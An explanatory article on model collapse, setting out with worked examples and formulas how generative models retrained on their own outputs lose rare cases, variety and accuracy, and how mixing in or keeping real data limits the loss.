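# Whether models trained on their own outputs lose touch with reality

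## What it means for a model to lose touch with reality

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a computer system that learns a probability distribution from examples and can produce new examples from it. Early generative models learned almost entirely from real data, which come from people or from the world, such as books, photographs and recordings. Newer ones increasingly learn from synthetic data, which models produce. The web is the largest source of text for training new language models, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that by August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages held text that a language model had written or edited. Developers also make synthetic data on purpose, because the supply of unused real data is shrinking.

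Researchers use the term "model collapse" when they study whether models degrade by learning from model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next, so that later models "mis-perceive reality". The phrase suggests a comparison with people in sensory deprivation experiments, who sometimes report seeing or hearing things that are not there. How well the comparison holds depends on what a model can lose.

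### Learning, sampling and the next round

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, put the aim of a generative model in one line. Some unknown distribution $p_{data}(x)$ gives the probability of every possible example $x$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (its weights, often billions of numbers) until

$$p_\theta(x) \approx p_{data}(x).$$

Nobody can inspect $p_{data}$ directly, so a model is trained on a finite set of examples from it. Common cases appear many times in this set, while cases from the tail, the rare part of the distribution, appear once or never. The trained model then generates new examples by sampling at random from $p_\theta$, so it produces high-probability outputs often and improbable ones rarely.

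Language models sample in small pieces. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. As Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is a product, with one factor for each token given all the tokens before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

After "the cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a 40% probability and "floor" 15%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. It draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next one. Setting the "temperature" of the draw below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and Xie and Hu point out that low temperatures prune rare events from the resulting text. A model can therefore have learned about rare events and still leave them out of what it writes.

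A round consists of training a model, sampling from it and using the samples to train the next model. Xie and Hu write the training data at round $t$ as a mixture,

$$\mathcal{D}_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0+\lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is that of the current model, and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. With $\lambda_t=0.3$, about 30 of every 100 training examples come from the model. If $\lambda_t=1$ in every round, and nobody selects or corrects the samples, the result is a closed loop: no information from outside the model enters the training data. The condition about selection is easy to overlook. A person or program that throws out bad samples adds information by choosing, even though a model wrote every word that remains.

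The web as a whole is far from a closed loop, and its structure is more complicated than the formula. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) allows for synthetic data from models several generations old, not only from the immediate predecessor.

### Coverage, accuracy and calibration

"Touch with reality" can mean at least three things for a model. Coverage is the share of the real distribution's variety that the model can still produce. Factual accuracy is the share of its statements that are true. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

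A hypothetical clinic shows how these can differ. Of every 100 patients with a cough, 90 have a cold, 9 have influenza and 1 has tuberculosis. Three models diagnose the patients and write the records, but none can use the symptoms to tell the diseases apart. Model A always diagnoses a cold, with 90% confidence. Model B does the same with 100% confidence. Model C picks diagnoses at random in the true proportions, with 90% confidence when it picks a cold, 9% for influenza and 1% for tuberculosis.

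| Model | Illnesses in its records | Correct diagnoses | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 3 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 90% | 10 percentage points |
| C | 3 of 3 | about 82% | 0 |

Model C is right with probability $0.90^2+0.09^2+0.01^2\approx 0.82$. Model A ties for the best accuracy and is perfectly calibrated, but it no longer produces two of the three illnesses. A developer who trained the next model on A's records would give it no cases of tuberculosis to learn from, and A's accuracy and calibration scores would not have revealed this. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that any classifier that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated, whatever case it is given.

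Average scores hide lost coverage of rare cases. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes population risk (a model's expected error over the whole real distribution) from tail risk (its expected error on rare cases). If tuberculosis makes up 1% of cases and a model starts with the same error on every case, doubling its error on tuberculosis raises its average error by only 1%.

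Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Some define collapse as rising average error, others as shrinking variety or vanishing tails, and one as the appearance of outputs that the real distribution does not contain. Researchers using different definitions have disagreed about whether the same result is collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained a generator of face images over several rounds, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another group concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. None of the eight definitions specifically concerns how confident a model says it is.

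A language model's real distribution is a distribution of texts, and people write false things. A model could therefore match human writing perfectly and repeat its misconceptions in proportion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in the training text among the sources of errors in the output. The paper also describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Such a system need never state a falsehood, but it covers almost none of the language.

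Calibration has the most exact definition. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. To turn this into a single score, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

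where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc is the fraction of them that are correct and conf is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 100 at full confidence, and gets 80 right in each group. With a separate bin for each group, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.20 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.20. With all 200 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the mean of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this example it is 0.20, against 0.16 for a model with the same answers that stated 80% throughout. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. The model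 that stated 80% throughout is well calibrated but still scores worse than a model that is always right and always certain, which scores zero.

Accuracy and calibration can differ in real models, as they do in the clinic example. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but far more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of networks that were both accurate and well calibrated. For language models, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence with each answer. It reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because its Brier score (lower is better) and that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6,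 both round to 0.103. The result from a human volunteer is stronger evidence. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 82.7%, but had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and giving 25% confidence each time.

A generative model can also be calibrated without stating any confidence. Kalai and colleagues take the set $A$ of all texts whose probability under the model exceeds a threshold, and compare the set's total probability under the model, $\hat p(A)$, with its total under the real distribution, $p(A)$. The gap $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$ measures miscalibration. A model that has learned nothing about language and spreads its probability evenly over every possible text gets $\delta=0$, because no text passes the threshold and both totals are zero. Good calibration,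 in this sense or the everyday one, is weak evidence that a model is in touch with reality.

### Retraining, conversation and deprivation

Retraining a model on its own output is different from feeding that output back as input during a conversation, though the two are easy to confuse. In a conversation, a chatbot computes each new token from text that includes its earlier replies, but its weights stay fixed. Ott describes how language models can nevertheless pick up a task from examples in their input, an ability known as in-context learning, and they learn from bad examples as well as good ones.

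Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested ten models on problems preceded by wrong answers, either from the user or from the model itself, and compared the results with those for the problems alone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Even when the earlier answer was correct, the models tended to repeat it and tried fewer alternatives. The researchers planted the mistakes, in some tests by picking a wrong option at random, so the figures show how much earlier mistakes hurt performance, not how often models make them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that in long tasks, accuracy at the hundredth turn also fell as the share of errors in earlier turns rose, even in larger models.

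Ott calls this kind of deterioration during long generations context collapse. It can look like model collapse, with more errors and less variety, but it is easily fixed by deleting the history, after which the model performs as it did before. After retraining, the loss is in the weights instead, and the samples carry it into the next model unless somebody has kept the older weights or the real data.

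A brain cut off from its senses fits neither description. No successor learns from its output, and it has no frozen weights, since the connections between its neurons keep changing while it is in use. It has lost its current input but still has everything it learned before the deprivation began.

### Two senses of "hallucination"

Psychiatrists and AI researchers mean different things by "hallucination". *Studying Hallucinations Within the NIMH RDoC Framework* uses Aleman and Larøi's definition of a hallucination as a conscious sensory experience that occurs without corresponding stimulation of the sense organ and is real enough to resemble a true perception. A model hallucination, unlike this perceptual kind, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to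 answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), though the birthday is in autumn.

That exchange involves no perception. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue that "confabulation" is a better clinical term than "hallucination". A patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory with a plausible invention and sincerely takes it for a memory. The researchers would not apply the term to a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text, which is merely misinformed, although AI researchers usually call both kinds of error "hallucination". They find a closer match to perceptual hallucination in OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or unclear. Even there, they say the similarity is only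 in behaviour. Whisper computes likely text from acoustic features, with no experience of a voice and no process that mistakes inner speech for an outside speaker.

### The brain as a generative model

The comparison between deprived people and self-trained models would be little more than a pun on "hallucination" were it not for an idea from neuroscience: the brain, too, may work with an internal generative model. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, explain it with a child who sees a banana from many angles. The images on the retina all differ, and the child learns the hidden cause they share. Perception then means working back from sensory data $X$ to a cause $Z$ by Bayes' rule,

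$$p(Z\mid X)\propto p(X\mid Z)\,p(Z),$$

where $p(Z)$ is the prior, the expectation that the brain brings along, and $p(X\mid Z)$ is how well the data fit each cause. If the data fit every cause equally well, as they would in complete darkness, that factor drops out and only the prior remains. The same machinery can run forwards, from a cause to imagined data, as when the child pictures a banana that nobody has ever seen.

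Nalluru and colleagues propose that learning from self-generated data is part of normal brain function. In their account, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, generates sequences of activity during rest and sleep that serve as training data for the rest of the system. Their computational example is the Helmholtz machine, an early neural network that alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, data from the world drive the network. In the "sleep" phase, the network generates its own examples from known causes, such as "banana", so it can use them to train the part that recognises causes. That part is therefore fitted to the generated data, which may not be distributed like data from the world. Only the wake phases bring in data that could correct the difference.

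Researchers disagree about how literally to take all this. *The hippocampus as a generative model* offers a proposal, supported by recordings from rodents and by theory. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* objects that accounts of perception as inference have become so flexible that they can explain anything. Such an account would fit a brain that hallucinates without input as well as one that does not. To be useful in comparing brains with models, it has to specify how much weight the brain gives its prior as the input fades, and how quickly that weight changes.

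## How retraining on a model's own samples loses information

In the simplest closed loop, the model only counts how often each diagnosis appears. Suppose the clinic's diagnoses are 90% colds, 9% influenza and 1% tuberculosis. The model learns these shares and writes 100 new records by drawing at random from them. The next model counts those records, writes 100 of its own, and so on. Each model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly, but information is still lost because 100 random draws rarely match the shares they came from.

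### Resampling categories

On average, one draw in 100 is tuberculosis. The chance that none of them is tuberculosis is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

The next model gives tuberculosis a probability of zero 37% of the time. Because a model can only generate diseases it has counted, tuberculosis cannot return in any later round. The rest of the time, tuberculosis survives with a share of 1%, 2% or more, and its share in the next round again depends on chance. A later round can undo any rise or fall in the share, unless the share has reached zero or 100%.

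Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly such losses build up. By their formula, the chance that tuberculosis has gone is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. The speed depends on the expected number of copies per round, which is the number of samples $n$ times the share $p$. For a type that starts with many copies, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give a simple approximation:

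$$P(\text{extinct by round } t)\approx e^{-2np/t}.$$

A word with 1,000 expected copies per round is almost certain to survive 100 rounds but has a 37% chance of disappearing by round 2,000. A word with ten times as many expected copies would take ten times as many rounds to reach the same risk.

Benati and colleagues also tested the formula on a small neural network trained to predict a sequence that moves at random among 30 states. In each round, they retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own predictions, stopping when one state disappeared from its output. This took 310 rounds on average over 100 repetitions, and the spread of times closely matched the theory. Sampling noise alone was therefore enough to predict the first loss, at least for a small network with only 30 states to learn.

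*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that resampling is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift, which biologists have studied for about a century. Drift is the loss of gene variants by chance in a finite population, even when nothing selects against them, just as rare surnames die out in small villages.

Geneticists measure variety by the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population differ, which is $H=1-\sum_i p_i^2$. For the clinic's original shares it is 0.18. Now pick two records at random from the new set of $n$, allowing the same record twice. With probability $1/n$ they are the same record, and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the old shares, and differ with the old probability. The expected variety after $t$ rounds is therefore

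$$E[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t.$$

With $n=100$ it falls by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds.

Eventually only one type is left, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls "total collapse". Every record is in effect a copy of a record from the previous round, so after enough rounds all 100 records descend from a single original. Each original is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a type's chance of being the last one left equals its starting share: 90% for colds, 9% for influenza and 1% for tuberculosis. Shumailov and colleagues state the same result for any set of categories.

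### Why a share cannot settle in the middle

One type must eventually replace all the others because each type's share of the records is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. If tuberculosis makes up 2% of the records now, it will make up 2% of the next set on average.

A share also has bounds, 0 and 1, and a bounded martingale cannot go on fluctuating for ever. Its steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the total cannot exceed what fits between the bounds. The steps must therefore die away. In resampling, the variance of the next step is

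$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

which is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1. At any share in between, the next round brings fresh noise of the same size, so the share cannot stay there.

This argument requires the noise to persist. Suresh and colleagues point out that convergence alone does not prove collapse, since a martingale may settle at an intermediate value. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, study a loop where this can happen, in which each new sample is added to the dataset and old ones are never discarded. As the dataset grows, each new sample changes it less, so the shares move in smaller steps and can settle before any type has taken over. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, extend the collapse argument to a broad class of statistical models, for loops that replace all their data each round.

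### Fitting a bell curve

Many data are measurements, such as people's heights, rather than categories. The standard example for such data is a model that fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round the model draws $n$ numbers from its curve, and the next model fits a new curve to them.

The usual way to fit is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. For a bell curve, these are the sample mean $\bar x$ and

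$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

This estimate is slightly too small on average. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The sample mean misses the true one by $\sigma^2/n$ in squared distance on average, and the estimated variance falls short by exactly that amount. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by the same factor as in the clinic:

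$$E[\sigma_t^2]=\sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t.$$

With $n=100$, half the variance is gone after about 69 rounds and more than 99% after 500.

Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues both prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. This happens because the errors multiply. If one round raises the variance by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, the result is $1.1\times0.9=0.99$ of the original. The variance shrinks this way in most runs, but it grows enormous in a few, which keeps the average constant. With $n=100$, a typical corrected run loses half its variance in about 68 rounds. A typical uncorrected run, which also has the bias, takes only about 34.

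Averages can therefore mislead badly here. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analysed a version in which the model knows the mean and estimates only the variance, without bias. After $t$ rounds the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\left[\left(1+\frac2n\right)^t-1\right]\sigma^4.$$

For $n=100$ and 1,000 rounds, this is about 400 million times $\sigma^4$, mostly because of very rare runs in which the curve becomes extremely wide. In a typical run, the variance falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. A researcher who defined collapse by average error and one who defined it by lost variety would both report collapse, but they would be describing different runs.

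The mean drifts as well. Each new mean differs from the last by a random amount, and these differences shrink as the curve narrows, so the loop ends in a spike at a random place. With maximum likelihood, the variance of the spike's position around the starting mean is exactly $\sigma_0^2$, so the spike lands as far from that mean, on average, as a single draw from the original curve would. If 100 laboratories each ran a separate loop from the same starting curve, each final model would have lost its variety, but the 100 spikes would be spread about as widely as the original data.

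This loss is slow when samples are plentiful. With a million samples per round, the expected variance takes about 690,000 rounds to halve, far more than anyone would run. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse from sampling alone could take very long in practice, provided that models fit their data nearly as well as possible. But a rare type with only one or two expected copies can vanish in the first round, however large the whole dataset is. If common material degrades within a few rounds, something other than sampling noise must be contributing.

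### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that compound over rounds of retraining. They consider the primary one to be statistical approximation error, which comes from using a finite number of samples and would disappear with infinitely many. It is the only one of the three in the clinic loop.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the real distribution exactly. One example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. Suppose the humps are centred at $-3$ and $3$, each with a variance of 1. The best single curve peaks at 0, where it gives about 28 times the real probability density, so the model generates many samples near a value that is rare in the real data. More data would not help. By itself, though, this error occurs only when the first model is fitted to the real data, because a bell curve can represent the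 output of another bell curve perfectly.

Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training, which can happen because the training method favours some solutions over others or because the objective rewards the wrong thing. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model able to represent anything. Unlike the error from fitting a one-humped model to two-humped data, it can recur in every round of training. If the error is always in the same direction, the deviations accumulate instead of partly cancelling. Xu and colleagues show that a substantial bias in estimation speeds up collapse, and that the number of samples per round must then grow faster to prevent it.

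Training errors can also slow the losses down. Gilestro ran several neural networks through the same loop and compared them with exact resampling. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items that were missing from their training data. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, and an absent type could return. But they also kept producing spurious items and gave real ones the wrong frequencies. A network that generates images of handwritten digits instead concentrated on its most common outputs, and went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds. The rule that a lost type never returns is therefore only approximate for neural networks, though it is exact for a model that sets its probabilities by counting the items in its training data.

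Some errors don't fit neatly under any of the three headings. A diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers usually stop slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise in the result. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove that stopping early is enough to make the model drift over rounds of retraining, even if it learns perfectly and has unlimited samples. Each round blurs the distribution a little more, and fine detail disappears first. Two humps at $-3$ and $3$ would merge into one after about 220 rounds if each round stopped 0.01 time units early, on the scale the paper uses. If the model trains only on its own samples, the distribution approaches a bell curve with a variance of 1. That curve may be wider than the original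 data, so losing structure does not always mean a narrower range.

### How sampling choices set the direction

Developers rarely sample from a model exactly as it was trained. They often adjust the temperature $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each output to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at $T=1$ leaves each output's share unchanged. Temperatures below 1 increase the shares of likely outputs, and temperatures above 1 increase the shares of unlikely ones. When the samples become the next model's training data, the adjustment is applied again to shares it has already distorted. The table shows the effect on the clinic's records when each round has so many samples that chance has no effect.

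| | Cold | Influenza | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| $T=0.5$, one round | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| $T=0.5$, two rounds | 99.99% | 0.01% | below 0.00001% |
| $T=2$, one round | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| $T=2$, two rounds | 53% | 30% | 17% |

Even a mild temperature setting has a large effect when repeated. At $T=0.9$, tuberculosis falls from one record in 100 to about one in 400,000 after ten rounds. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward common outcomes in every round. Generating more synthetic data doesn't correct this shift, although it does reduce sampling noise, which has no consistent direction.

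High temperatures don't preserve the tail accurately either. At $T=2$, the three diseases end up almost equally common after ten rounds, so the records overstate the frequency of tuberculosis by a factor of 33. The equivalent result in a language model would be noise, with every available word equally likely.

Marchi and colleagues prove that both kinds of degeneration occur even when the original data stay in the growing dataset, as long as the models learn accurately and little outside data is added. At temperatures below 1, the model most likely ends up producing only a few outputs, and if it learns perfectly, almost always just one. Above 1, some outputs end up almost never appearing, and the rest appear about equally often. Each output's share can stay near its starting value only if the temperature is exactly 1 and the training errors average out. The researchers think this is unlikely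 on the public web, because every contributing model would have to sample without any adjustment.

Other settings remove the tail outright. Top-$k$ sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If the clinic's model used top-$p$ sampling with a total of 95%, tuberculosis would be certain to disappear in the first round, because colds and influenza already cover 99%. These settings are useful because very improbable tokens are often mistakes. Leaving them out makes a single answer more coherent, but it can make the output worse as training data.

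### Why more synthetic data stops helping

Models usually improve as their training data grow, and researchers summarise the improvement in scaling laws, which often have the form of a power of the amount of data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, show how a missing tail breaks this pattern. They assume that the types in the real data follow a power law. If $i$ is a type's rank, from commonest to rarest, its probability is

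$$p_i\propto i^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1.$$

Word frequencies roughly follow such a law. A few words are very common, and many rare words together make up a noticeable share of any text.

Their simplest learner memorises the right answer for every type it has seen and fails on all others. Its error is therefore the total real probability of the types it has not seen. After $N$ real examples, it has seen most types with a probability above about $1/N$, which are those ranked up to about $N^{1/\beta}$. Adding up the probabilities beyond that rank gives an error proportional to $N^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, which keeps falling as $N$ grows.

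Now suppose the examples come from a model that never produces anything beyond rank $k$. The error becomes, up to constant factors,

$$E\approx N^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

The second term is the real probability of everything beyond the cut. It does not depend on $N$, so more samples from the same model cannot reduce it. Once $N$ exceeds about $k^\beta$, extra data make almost no difference.

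If $\beta=3/2$ and the cut is at rank 10,000, the formula becomes $E\approx N^{-1/3}+0.01$, ignoring constant factors. With a million synthetic examples, the two terms are equal and the error is about 0.02. With a billion, the error is about 0.011, whereas a billion real examples would reduce it to about 0.001.

A finite training set cuts off the tail even if nobody does so deliberately. A generator's $N_0$ real training examples cover only about the first $N_0^{1/\beta}$ ranks. With $\beta=3/2$ and a million examples, that is again 10,000. A successor trained on a billion of the generator's outputs would do little better than one trained on the original million examples, because copying does not add new types.

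Dohmatob and colleagues add a term of $N_0^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$ for each round, so after $m$ rounds the floor under the error is $mN_0^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. This looks too pessimistic for plain resampling. The extinction formula of Benati and colleagues implies that types that started with fewer than about $m$ expected copies are likely to be gone after $m$ rounds. That gives a floor of about $(m/N_0)^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, so with $\beta=3/2$, ten rounds would roughly double the floor rather than multiply it by ten.

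A learner that only memorises is also a pessimistic model of a neural network, which can sometimes work out rare cases from common ones. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Among random pairs, the divisor $d$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/d^2$, so large divisors form the tail. They trained one model on 300,000 correct examples and used its answers to train others. The error of these later models levelled off as their training data increased, and they failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct answers had learned.

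## How much outside data prevents collapse

Once a training loop has completely lost a disease, a word or a kind of image, only outside data can bring it back. How much it takes depends on what developers do with their old data. Researchers have tried replacing all of it with the newest model's samples in each round, accumulating it by adding new samples to the old, and mixing in fresh real data. Some conclude that one outside example per round can be enough to prevent collapse, while others conclude that even 0.1% synthetic data can cause it.

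### Replace, accumulate or refresh

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared three training loops for image generators. Their main models were StyleGAN2, first trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, first trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is the difference between the feature statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. They also measured quality and variety separately.

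In the fully synthetic loop, each model trained only on its predecessor's output. With unadjusted sampling, all three measures got worse, and the digits were illegible by the tenth round. When sampling favoured typical images, the digits stayed legible but variety shrank faster.

The second loop kept all the original photographs in the training set, along with a growing number of synthetic ones. The faces deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

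In the third loop, which added fresh real data every round, the error settled at a stable level. In a simulation with bell curves, each round used 100 fresh real samples and 900 synthetic ones. After a few rounds, the error was the same whether the first model had been fitted to 100 real samples or 1,000. Modest amounts of synthetic data helped, because they carried over information from the real data of earlier rounds. When sampling favoured typical outputs, however, too much synthetic data gave worse results than the fresh real data alone, and the amount of synthetic data that could be added without harm stopped growing as the supply of real data increased.

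Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, were more optimistic about keeping old data. They argued that replacing it with model output is unrealistic, because the existing web remains available when a new model comes out. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error in predicting unseen stories rose from round to round, and by the eighth round a model was producing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell.

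An accumulated dataset is also larger, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old stories with ever larger synthetic collections, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment shows whether models stay close to a fixed collection of text, not whether they stay close to human writing.

Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules. For faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses. The two groups therefore got similar results on faces but interpreted them differently.

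Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each model learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs, using $T$ examples per round with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its successor learns from its predictions, with new noise added. After $n$ rounds the expected squared errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}.$$

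Every round adds the same amount of squared error when new data replaces the old, but later rounds add less when the data accumulates. The examples from round $i$ then make up only $1/i$ of the dataset when they arrive, so their noise moves the fit $1/i$ as much as the first round's did and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. Over any number of rounds, the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$ times the first model's error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

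| Regime | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, same amount of data each round | 10 | 100 |
| Replace, with a synthetic dataset that grows each round | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the damage but never brings the error below its starting value. It also takes more and more computation, because the hundredth model has to train on 100 times as much data as the first.

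Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues checked the result in *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), using three settings in which earlier researchers had demonstrated collapse. They fitted bell curves in several dimensions, built distributions by placing a small bump on every data point, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model on a dataset of helpful answers. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings. Accumulation did not, although the language model still seems to have worsened slightly. Its loss with accumulation rose about 1.5%, from 1.098 on Hugging Face's page for what appears to be the second-round model to 1.114 on the page for the fifth-round model.

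Kazdan and colleagues also tested a setup in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose computing power grows more slowly than the web. The error rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement. They also found that a little synthetic data reduced the error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased it when real data were plentiful.

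### One outside example per round

Jangjoo and colleagues found the smallest requirement, in work that *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026. They studied exponential families, which are distributions of the form

$$f(s\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Bigl(\sum_a\theta_a\,\phi_a(s)\Bigr).$$

Each $\phi_a(s)$ is a feature of the example $s$, such as whether a clinic record mentions influenza. The parameter $\theta_a$ sets how strongly that feature raises or lowers the probability, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bell curves and the clinic's category shares both belong to this class.

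Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters so that the model's average for each feature equals the average in its training data. In a closed loop, each average is therefore a martingale, like the shares in the clinic's records, and collapse is certain if the features are bounded. One of the paper's examples is the Ising model, a physics model of $N$ small magnets that each point up or down. When the magnets did not influence one another, every loop ended with all of them pointing the same way in every sample. This took a number of rounds roughly proportional to $N$ times the number of samples per round. When they did, a loop could also get stuck with, say, exactly seven of ten pointing up, though which seven still varied from sample to sample, so collapse in this sense doesn't have to mean a single output.

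Jangjoo and colleagues then opened the loop. In every round the model trains on $M$ of its own samples plus $m$ examples from an outside distribution $q$. It may also use a prior $p_0(\theta)$, a distribution that favours some parameter values before any data come in. Training then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior. If $M$ is large, the parameters keep wandering, and in the long run they visit each value with a frequency given by the stationary distribution

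$$p_{st}(\theta)=c\;p_0(\theta)^{2u}\,e^{-2m\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)}.$$

The switch $u$ is 1 if training uses the prior and 0 if it does not. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{f(s\mid\theta)}.$$

It is zero when the model matches the outside distribution, and it becomes large when the model gives very low probability to things that do happen. The more outside examples there are, the more sharply the formula penalises a mismatch. The constant $c$ makes the total probability equal to 1. If no finite $c$ can do this, there is no stationary distribution and the model collapses. This happens without a prior or outside data, when the formula gives equal weight to every point in an infinite range.

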